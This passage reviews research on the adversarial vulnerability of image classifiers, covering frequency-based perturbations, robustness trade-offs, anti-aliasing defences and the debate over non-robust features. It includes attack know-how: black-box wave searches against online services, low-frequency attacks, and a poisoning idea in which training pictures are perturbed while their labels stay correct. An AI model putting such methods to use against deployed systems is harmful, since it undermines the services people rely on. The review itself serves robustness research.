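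Ercan measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all classes. On Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, the score rose from 52.90 to 53.53 per cent. Processing a picture took 87.5 milliseconds instead of 20.8, about 4.2 times as long.

Averaging predictions often helps regardless of why they differ, so Ercan also tried four ordinary shifts that ignored the patch size. These reached 53.22 per cent. About half of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the half-patch offsets, and the remaining 0.31 points were measured on only one set of pictures. Using sixteen offsets instead of four added only 0.05 points and took four times the computation.

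The gain was somewhat larger near the outlines of objects, where patches are most likely to contain two classes. Within 5 pixels of an outline, the score rose from 30.7 to 31.6 per cent with one encoder and from 24.5 to 26.4 per cent with another. The stage at which the results are combined also matters. When Ercan averaged the patch embeddings of the shifted pictures before the attention layers, the score on street photographs fell from 51.9 to 44.5 per cent in a version of the model trained on computer-game scenes.

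Nobody has reported using the method on the grid-counting task, where it ought to have a larger effect. If the cell borders line up with the patch borders, shifting the picture by half a patch horizontally and vertically puts every cell border in the middle of a patch. A user of a closed model cannot average its internal scores but could send the picture several times with margins of different widths and compare the answers. If the software resizes the picture, the user has to adjust the margin widths in proportion. For GPT-4o and a 448-pixel canvas, half a patch is 7 pixels in the uploaded picture.

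## Stripe and wave noise, and the frequencies of adversarial perturbations

Faint stripes laid over an ordinary photograph can change the label a model gives it, even though a person still recognises the object at once. The simplest such pattern is a single wave, which has one direction and one spatial frequency and looks like soft, evenly spaced stripes.

### One wave on every photograph

In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added the same wave to every photograph in an ImageNet test and counted how often four CNNs changed their labels. The wave altered each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels in one test and 20 in another. For comparison, they added random noise within the same limits. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

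| Network | Random noise, 10 levels | One wave, 10 levels | Random noise, 20 levels | One wave, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2 | 34.6 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| DenseNet | 9.5 | 36.8 | 16.7 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5 | 38.7 | 16.1 | 68.5 |
| VGG-16 | 11.5 | 49.7 | 19.7 | 76.3 |

They found this wave by trying every frequency and keeping the one that changed the most labels on average across the networks. The search needs only a network's labels, so an attacker could run it against an online service without knowing the weights.

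Other researchers had already computed universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed patterns that mislead a network on a large share of pictures. At 10 levels, the best of these for each network changed 45.5 to 64.8 per cent of the labels, 11 to 19 points more than the wave did. But computing such a pattern means choosing about 150,000 pixel values, while the wave needs only a horizontal and a vertical frequency.

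On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Tsuzuku and Sato picked the most harmful wave for each network. At 10 levels, these waves changed 72 to 96 per cent of the labels, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for random noise.

The way convolution works offers an explanation. A convolution with a stride of 1 turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, though it may change the wave's strength and position. If the first layer multiplies the strength of a wave of frequency f by g₁(f), the second by g₂(f), and so on, a stack of L layers multiplies it by

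g₁(f) × g₂(f) × … × g_L(f).

Ten layers that each strengthen a wave by 50% make it about 58 times as strong. Random noise spreads its strength over all frequencies, so little of it is at the frequencies the network amplifies most.

Tsuzuku and Sato prove that a stack of such layers amplifies a single wave more than any other pattern if the stack has no ReLUs and images wrap around at the edges. If a layer has a stride above 1, the most amplified pattern can be a mixture of waves that fold onto the same frequency. Aliasing therefore gives an attacker several ways to produce the same wave inside the network, but the network can be sensitive to waves even without aliasing.

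Real networks contain ReLUs, so the proof does not establish the explanation for them, but two tests support it. Changing one pixel as much as possible altered almost no labels, so the networks were not sensitive to every kind of change. A multilayer perceptron, an older kind of network that connects every unit to every pixel instead of sliding filters over the picture, mostly lacked the CNNs' sensitivity to particular frequencies.

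### Fourier heat maps

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used single waves to map which frequencies cause a network the most trouble. They start with a wave U that has horizontal frequency i and vertical frequency j, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. They then add it to each colour channel of a picture X:

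X′ = X + r v U

Here v is a fixed strength and r is randomly +1 or −1; changing its sign swaps the light and dark stripes. They do this to many test pictures (1,000 from CIFAR-10, or the whole ImageNet validation set) and colour one point of the map according to the share that the network labels wrongly. Repeating the test for other pairs of frequencies fills in the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. Since v stays the same, a difference between two points reflects how the network responds to those frequencies, not the amount of noise.

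On CIFAR-10, v was 4. Spread over 32 by 32 pixels, that changes a typical pixel by 4/32 = 0.125 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 of 255 levels. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by about 18 levels. These stripes are usually visible, so the maps show how well a network tolerates obvious noise.

An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the worst waves reduced accuracy to below 30 per cent, and stronger ones (v = 24) to below 10 per cent. This result is compatible with Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies and fairly robust to the highest ones. The ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues stops at 31 cycles per image, or about 0.14 cycles per pixel, so it does not show the highest frequencies.

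### Robustness to high frequencies at the cost of low ones

Yin and colleagues also mapped the errors of networks trained on altered pictures. One was trained with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount. Another was trained adversarially, which means it learned to label pictures correctly despite perturbations designed to fool it, computed as it trained. Both methods greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest.

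The same trade-off appeared with CIFAR-10-C's artificially corrupted images. Noise and pixelation mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly affect low ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
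| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |

AutoAugment trains the network on a varied mixture of image changes. It improved accuracy on every kind of damage except pixelation, even with brightness and contrast changes removed from the mixture to avoid training on the kinds of damage used in the test. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, although AutoAugment also made the network less robust at some frequencies.

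Yin and colleagues found that training on low-frequency noise can make a network worse at handling fog. They used random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. The noise didn't reproduce the way fog's waves combine into a haze, so a heat map can't predict how a network will handle every kind of damage.

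The researchers suggest that low frequencies are harder to protect because they contain most of the contrast in photographs. A network can learn to ignore fine detail and still recognise most objects, but ignoring the broad layout of light and dark would leave it with little information.

### The frequencies people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared networks with people using critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. Experimenters add noise in one frequency range at a time and measure how much it takes to stop someone recognising the picture. If a little noise is enough, the person must have been relying on those frequencies.

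Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 classes, such as bear, bicycle and clock. The photographs were grey and had only 20 per cent of their original contrast, which left room to add strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. The noise came in seven bands, each one octave wide, so the highest frequency in each band was twice the lowest. The bands ranged from under 2 cycles per image to about 112, the Nyquist limit for a picture 224 pixels wide.

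For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 per cent. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height.

People's curve was 1.00 octave wide, meaning that the highest frequency in the band they relied on was twice the lowest. Earlier experiments with letters and plain stripes found about the same width. The networks' curves ranged from 2.30 octaves for a ViT to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so the highest frequency in their bands was between 5 and 63 times the lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to impair people's recognition can therefore still disrupt a network.

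Differences in the test conditions may explain part of the gap. The people took the test online with unlimited time, at viewing distances the researchers could not control. The networks were trained mostly on colour photographs with normal contrast, so the faded grey test pictures differed from their training images even before noise was added.

Adversarial training widened the band further. In Yin and colleagues' heat maps, adversarial training made a network more robust at high frequencies. The two results seem to conflict, but the width of the curve does not measure how sensitive the network is at a given frequency. The reduced contrast may also have mattered, because adversarially trained networks handle low contrast worse than ordinary ones.

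Among the adversarially trained networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, those with wider bands resisted adversarial perturbations better. This result does not support their suggestion that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, although narrowing the band might still protect networks from the filtered noise used in this test.

### Stripes, mosaics and other overlays

A pattern with hard edges contains many frequencies, so it disturbs a picture less selectively than a wave or a band of noise. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to test 58 models, including several trained on huge collections of web pictures. These collections already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs, so a high score on ImageNet-C may show only that a model was trained on similar damage. The researchers therefore wanted distortions that hardly ever occur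 online.

They produced six distortions, each at five strengths:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent vertical strokes.
- **Glitched** moves parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes the squares of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker.
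- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a darkened laboratory and then chose one of 16 classes, so random guesses would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" column shows the highest model score for each distortion, and these scores came from different models.

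| Distortion | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 45.4 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 65.1 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 80.1 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 54.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 36.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |

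The best models far outperformed people on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, and roughly matched them on glitched pictures and vertical lines. People did better on mosaics and beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The ResNet-50 did much worse than the average person on everything.

The two vision-language models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent overall, above the average person (47.0) but below the best person (55.2). Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the VLMs of 2026 would perform.

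High scores do not mean the models recognise objects the way people do. At the highest strength, the stickers cover over 90 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models guess the class from small visible parts of the background. They also measured how consistently models and people made mistakes on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No model scored much above 0.4.

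Alignment between the checkerboard and a ViT's patches can't be the main reason for the high scores. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the squares of a 14 by 14 grid are 16 pixels wide, so they can line up exactly with 16-pixel patches and make each patch uniformly lighter or darker. But the top score of 98.6 per cent came from a ViT with 14-pixel patches, which do not line up with the squares, while a smaller ViT with 16-pixel patches reached 71.4 per cent.

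Li and colleagues also tested whether the distortions had made the objects unidentifiable. They trained a large ViT on other pictures with the same six distortions, which raised its accuracy on pictures with the strongest vertical lines from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information to identify most objects, but the model needed training on such distortions to use it.

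### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Unlike the overlays, an adversarial perturbation depends on the network's weights. Attackers commonly compute it by one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

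Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the largest change allowed, and the gradient measures how strongly the error responds to each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it usually finds more harmful perturbations.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of the evidence for adversarial perturbations being high-frequency came from CIFAR-10. Many researchers had assumed that they were high-frequency because people rarely notice them. Early defences that blurred pictures or compressed them as JPEGs reinforced this assumption because they seemed to work, but the paper notes that they were much less convincing on larger photographs.

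Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies for an ordinary network. The strength of photographs lies mostly at low frequencies, so these perturbations contain a lot of high-frequency detail by comparison. This may be why some people describe them as high-frequency and others do not. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

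Researchers also disagree about which frequencies dominate universal perturbations. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of research on adversarial robustness, cites work that found that high frequencies dominate the successful ones. Tsuzuku and Sato examined universal perturbations for six ImageNet networks and found them concentrated at the low and middle frequencies that such networks are most sensitive to.

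Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide. They divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies and measured how strongly each one in a PGD perturbation affected the network's answer. For ordinary networks, high frequencies mattered most on CIFAR-10, while low and middle frequencies mattered most on the other two datasets. Adversarial training shifted the emphasis to low frequencies on CIFAR-10, but these were already among the most important on the other two.

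The difference from CIFAR-10 remained when Maiya and colleagues trained networks on shrunken versions of ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, so picture size does not seem to explain it. Size could have mattered because the same features have a higher spatial frequency per pixel in a smaller picture. For example, a wheel that is 100 pixels wide in an ImageNet photograph may be only 14 pixels wide in a small one. The difference also appeared with another CNN design and with another limit on the size of the perturbation.

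A training experiment suggests why the datasets differ. The team randomly removed 90 per cent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, then tested the networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks evidently depended much more on low frequencies, and attacks are most effective when they disturb the frequencies a network depends on.

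The dataset is only one influence on the frequencies of adversarial perturbations. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations shifted to lower frequencies when a network had learned to rely more on low frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that a network's dataset, training method and architecture all affect which frequencies it is sensitive to. Maiya and colleagues' claim that the frequencies are "simply dataset dependent" is therefore too strong, and their own CIFAR-10 results changed with adversarial training.

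The attack method also affects the perturbation's spectrum. Taking the sign of the gradient turns a smooth wave into flat steps, whose hard edges add high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues note that this happened in their own attacks when they limited the change to each pixel, even if they had restricted the gradient to low frequencies. Part of the high-frequency detail in a perturbation may therefore come from the attack method rather than a weakness of the network.

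An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) cites successful attacks that use only low frequencies, and more recent ones that combine low and high frequencies to be more effective. Maiya and colleagues found that people could not see the low-frequency perturbations in larger photographs either. A defence that only removes fine detail therefore leaves a model open to low-frequency attacks.

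On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training with mostly low-frequency perturbations made networks more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Training with mostly high-frequency perturbations preserved more of that accuracy but gave less protection.

### Does aliasing cause the vulnerability?

An attacker can use aliasing to hide a large change in fine detail. Suppose the attacker makes the columns of a grey picture alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker, which a person can hardly see. If the first layer keeps only the lighter columns, its whole map becomes 8 levels lighter. Blurring before the stride would prevent this, as it does for black and white columns.

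*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) cites earlier work by Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, who found that aliasing and adversarial vulnerability tend to occur together. Aliasing may cause the vulnerability, or some other property of the network may produce both. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested whether aliasing is a cause by reducing it and attacking the changed networks.

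They put blurs before the strides and around max-pooling. They also computed each ReLU on a finer grid and blurred the result before returning to the original grid. Blurring alone was not enough in a ResNet-50, so they changed the ReLU itself. If more than 40 per cent of the values in a feature map are negative, the new version raises the whole map until only 40 per cent are. Setting the remaining negative values to zero then alters less of the signal and should create fewer new frequencies.

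The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step PGD attack. The attack strength is the maximum change allowed to each pixel, presumably in brightness levels out of 255, though the paper gives no unit.

| Network | No attack | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| One blur at the input | 90.8 | 29.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
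| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.4 | 61.7 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.6 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 42.1 |
| Adversarial training, partly anti-aliased | 83.0 | 74.2 | 62.6 | 39.5 |

At strength 2, the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 82 percentage points and the anti-aliased network's by only 26. At strength 8, the anti-aliased network misclassified more than 94 per cent of the pictures. Anti-aliasing therefore protected the network considerably against weak attacks, but a slightly stronger attack could overcome most of that protection.

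The protection was weaker on TinyImageNet. Anti-aliasing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under an attack of strength 2 from 4.0 to 21.8 per cent, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 66.6 to 48.5 per cent. The weaker protection fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that perturbations of larger photographs rely more on low and middle frequencies, which an anti-aliasing filter must keep for the network to recognise anything. The two datasets also differ in picture size and difficulty, so frequency may not be the only reason.

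As with damaged pictures, an improvement after blurring does not prove that aliasing caused the errors, and here the altered ReLU also changes how the network responds to any input. Tsuzuku and Sato's argument gives another reason to expect some vulnerability to remain, since layers without strides can still amplify a faint wave many times over.

Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training improved accuracy against attacks that limit the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. At attack strength 8, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 38.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 26.3 to 47.1 per cent on TinyImageNet. Anti-aliasing did not help against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the kind the network had trained against. Anti-aliasing only the early layers usually gave most of the benefit. Anti-aliasing a whole network usually lengthened its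 training by 10 to 30 per cent, while adversarial training typically took three to four times as long as ordinary training.

A defence can seem strong because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker, even if the network is no harder to fool. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. The PGD attacks were adaptive in that they used the exact gradients of the anti-aliased networks. They also did more damage than the single-step FGSM attacks, as expected if the gradients were informative.

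But Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only gradient-based attacks. They did not try attacks that repeatedly change the picture and check the network's answer, which would still work if the gradients were misleading. They also did not use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that adjusts its own step sizes. Maiya and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack because the fixed steps of ordinary PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. A stronger attack could therefore lower the accuracies in the table, and the anti-aliased networks may be more vulnerable than they appear.

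## Predictions that follow detail people cannot see

A network can also depend on faint detail that was already in the original photograph. In 2019, researchers tested for this in two experiments. In one, they removed the finest detail from ordinary pictures. In the other, they trained a network on pictures whose labels matched faint changes made to the images but contradicted what a person would see.

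### Splitting a picture into coarse and fine parts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split each picture into two pictures that add up to the original. They computed the Fourier transform z of each colour channel and arranged it with the lowest frequencies at the centre. A radius r then decided which part each frequency went to:

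z_low(i, j) = z(i, j) if (i, j) lies within r of the centre, and 0 otherwise

z_high(i, j) = z(i, j) − z_low(i, j)

Transforming each part back gives a low-frequency component and a high-frequency component. The radius r is measured in cycles per image. In a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture, r = 12 is 12/32 = 0.375 cycles per pixel, or three quarters of the Nyquist limit. At this radius, a person sees the low-frequency component as almost the same as the original and the high-frequency component as nearly blank.

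Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reported its predictions for eight test pictures, including a truck and a cat. The network correctly labelled each original and its high-frequency component, which people hardly notice, but mislabelled every low-frequency component.

The eight pictures are selected examples, and the main paper does not give the share of test pictures that behave this way. Wang and colleagues also relied on their own judgment of what people can see instead of testing viewers. Some of the wrong labels may come from the ripples that a sharp frequency cut leaves beside edges, rather than from the missing detail.

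The researchers repeated the split using singular value decomposition, which separates a picture's dominant patterns from its weaker ones without sorting them by frequency. This method produced far fewer such examples. They concluded that the network was using something more specific than random noise.

Fine detail can make a network's predictions worse as well as better. Wang and colleagues split 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into low- and high-frequency components at r = 128, and tested a network that finds objects. It scored 35.6 per cent on the originals, 27.5 on the low-frequency components and 10.7 on the high-frequency ones. But in 1,684 of the photographs, the network recognised some objects better without the fine detail. The researchers could see no obvious reason for the improvement.

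If a network labels a picture correctly but mislabels its low-frequency component, which a person would still label correctly, then removing the fine detail is itself a successful adversarial perturbation. The network is therefore accurate on the picture but not robust to every change of that size. This matters less when the change is large, because an attacker normally has to stay within a small limit.

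### The coarse part comes first

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and regularly tested it on low-frequency versions of its training pictures to find out when a network learns coarse and fine detail. After one pass through the training set, it already labelled about 40 per cent of them correctly at r = 4, where only a rough blur remains. It learned the finer detail later, which raised its accuracy further.

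They then shuffled the labels, so that a picture's content no longer predicted its label and the network could only memorise. Training took 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar accuracy, and the network learned almost nothing about the r = 4 pictures. It apparently did not favour coarse patterns when they did not help predict the label.

The researchers also compared how much networks can learn from each component. They trained each network on one component alone and tested it on complete pictures, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

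| Radius r | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 75.2 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 77.1 | 12.8 |

Ordinary training gave 85.6 per cent accuracy. A network trained on the low-frequency pictures at r = 16 scored 8.5 percentage points lower, even though those pictures lack only the finest diagonal detail.

The right-hand column may understate the value of fine detail, which seems almost useless there despite the eight examples. Those networks were trained without the strong low frequencies found in the test pictures, and these may have overwhelmed whatever the networks had learned. A fairer test would remove the low frequencies from the test pictures too. Other researchers have trained networks on high-frequency components and found that they can learn to classify.

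### Two meanings of frequency

Reliance on fine detail may seem surprising because neural networks learn low-frequency functions first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) reported this tendency, called spectral bias, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) analysed it mathematically for a simplified kind of training. A network first fits its data with a low-frequency function, then adds higher and higher frequencies to improve the fit.

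But these papers are about the frequency of a function, which is how quickly the network's output changes as one picture gradually turns into another. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across a single picture. The two can be completely different. Take a row of pixels x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the score

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …

This score responds most strongly to columns that alternate between black and white, the finest stripes a grid can hold. As a function it is a straight line, because doubling the contrast of the stripes doubles the score. Now let m be the average brightness of the picture, from 0 to 1, and take

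g(x) = sin(100m)

The score g depends only on the picture's average brightness, its component at a spatial frequency of zero. But g rises and falls about 16 times as the picture brightens from black to white, so it is a high-frequency function. Spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions first, suggests that a network would learn f much sooner than g.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured the frequency of the functions that real classifiers learn on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found spectral bias in them too. On CIFAR-10, training techniques that improved accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. The paper also found that spectral bias is sensitive to the low spatial frequencies that dominate photographs, so the frequency of a learned function and the spatial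 frequency of an image are distinct but related.

Spectral bias therefore neither prevents networks from using fine detail nor fully explains why Wang and colleagues' network learned coarse detail first. They suggest that coarse patterns are a better guide to labels assigned by people, so using them reduces the network's error fastest. High-frequency components are also weaker, which may delay learning. In line with this, their network picked up more of both low- and high-frequency components with batch normalization, a common step that rescales values inside a network.

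### Smoothing the first filters

If a network's first filters changed only gradually from one weight to the next, they would hardly respond to fine detail. Wang and colleagues observed that adversarial training produces smoother first-layer filters, and asked whether smoothing the filters directly would also make a network more robust. They changed each weight w of a trained filter to

w + ρ × (the sum of its eight neighbours)

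where ρ sets the amount of smoothing. They did not retrain the network afterwards. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with ρ = 1 in the smoothed networks. The PGD attacks could change each pixel by 0.03 or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 8 or 23 brightness levels.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
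| Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8 | 33.7 | 13.1 |

Smoothing the filters lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on normal images by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by about 8 points, which was still worse than guessing. The adversarially trained network became less robust to the weaker attack, which matched the strength used in its training, and somewhat more robust to the stronger one. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

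Besides smoothing, the formula can amplify a filter's response, because it adds the neighbours without dividing by their number. At ρ = 1, the response to a plain area can be up to nine times as strong as before. Later layers had not been trained on such strong responses, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied hidden detail through adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they proposed that these perturbations alter real clues to the label. Many researchers instead regarded them as exploiting accidents, such as quirks a network picks up from too few examples.

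They call any number calculated from a picture a feature, for example a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most harmful change δ within the permitted limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

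To test whether such features exist in real pictures, the researchers built a new training set in three steps:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose a target class, say cat.
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network label the picture "cat".
3. They put the perturbed picture into the new set with the label "cat".

To a person, the resulting images look like mislabelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a total size of 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Spread evenly over the picture, that changes each colour value by about 2 of 255 brightness levels.

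In one version of the set, the researchers picked each picture's target class at random. In the other, the original class determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "bird". They trained a new network on each version and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
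|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed version is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call dogs "cat" and get nearly every ordinary picture wrong. The trained network was instead right far more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbation linked "cat" to real cats, so perturbations must contain features that also help to identify unaltered cats.

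This would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations.

### Clues that leak and perturbations that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the paper. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a weakness in the random version. A robust feature might have the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random targets make it unrelated to the new label, but the perturbation can push it slightly towards the target, for example from 1 to 0.9 or from −1 to −0.9. The sign is still wrong in half the pictures, but the feature now agrees slightly with the new label on average, and a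 network can learn from that.

Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust, and it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. So much of the 63.3 per cent may come from features that people can see. On the fixed version, the same method scored 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, because there the visible features point to the wrong class. The objection therefore does not apply to the 43.7 per cent.

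Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that carry no such features. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten others on the same data. His attack pushed the target towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. This should remove any clue that all the networks share and leave only the target's peculiarities.

His perturbations fooled the target network about 99 per cent of the time, as often as ordinary PGD. But they caused the same mistake in a newly trained network only 0.8 or 1.7 per cent of the time, depending on how he limited the change, compared with 52.1 and 82.5 per cent for PGD. He then repeated the training experiment with fixed target labels. The table shows how often the new networks gave ordinary pictures their true label, and how often they gave the wrong label that similar-looking pictures had in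 the training set.

| Perturbations in the training set | True label (%) | Label taught by visible content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, limit on total change | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total change | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new networks trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned what a person would have learned from the same images. A perturbation can therefore fool a network without containing anything that predicts the label.

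He also built an artificial task in which the data contain no fragile clue. Every picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve it while tolerating changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every picture.

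Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations rely on useful features, only that some do, so eliminating the rest would not remove the problem. They also read Nakkiran's result as support, because networks learned nothing useful from perturbations that did not transfer to other networks, as their account predicts.

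The two sides agree on most of the facts. In its reply, the team says networks trained on the fixed version follow the hidden clues more than the visible content. However, in Nakkiran's repeat, this was true when the total change was limited, but the visible content had more influence when the change to each pixel was limited.

Nakkiran reasons from the experiment that an attacker could sabotage training by perturbing the pictures while leaving every label correct. By the symmetry of the experiment, a network trained on these pictures would give ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures the attacker's chosen wrong label about 43.7 per cent of the time.

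### Do the features help with other kinds of training?

All these networks learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without them. They tried three training methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

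The researchers used networks trained with labels to make two sets of pictures, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained a network on each set with each training method, fitted a linear classifier to the network's output, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. On TinyImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 when the network learned from labels and 0.14 with diffusion training.

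Similarly, perturbations transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training rather than real properties of the objects.

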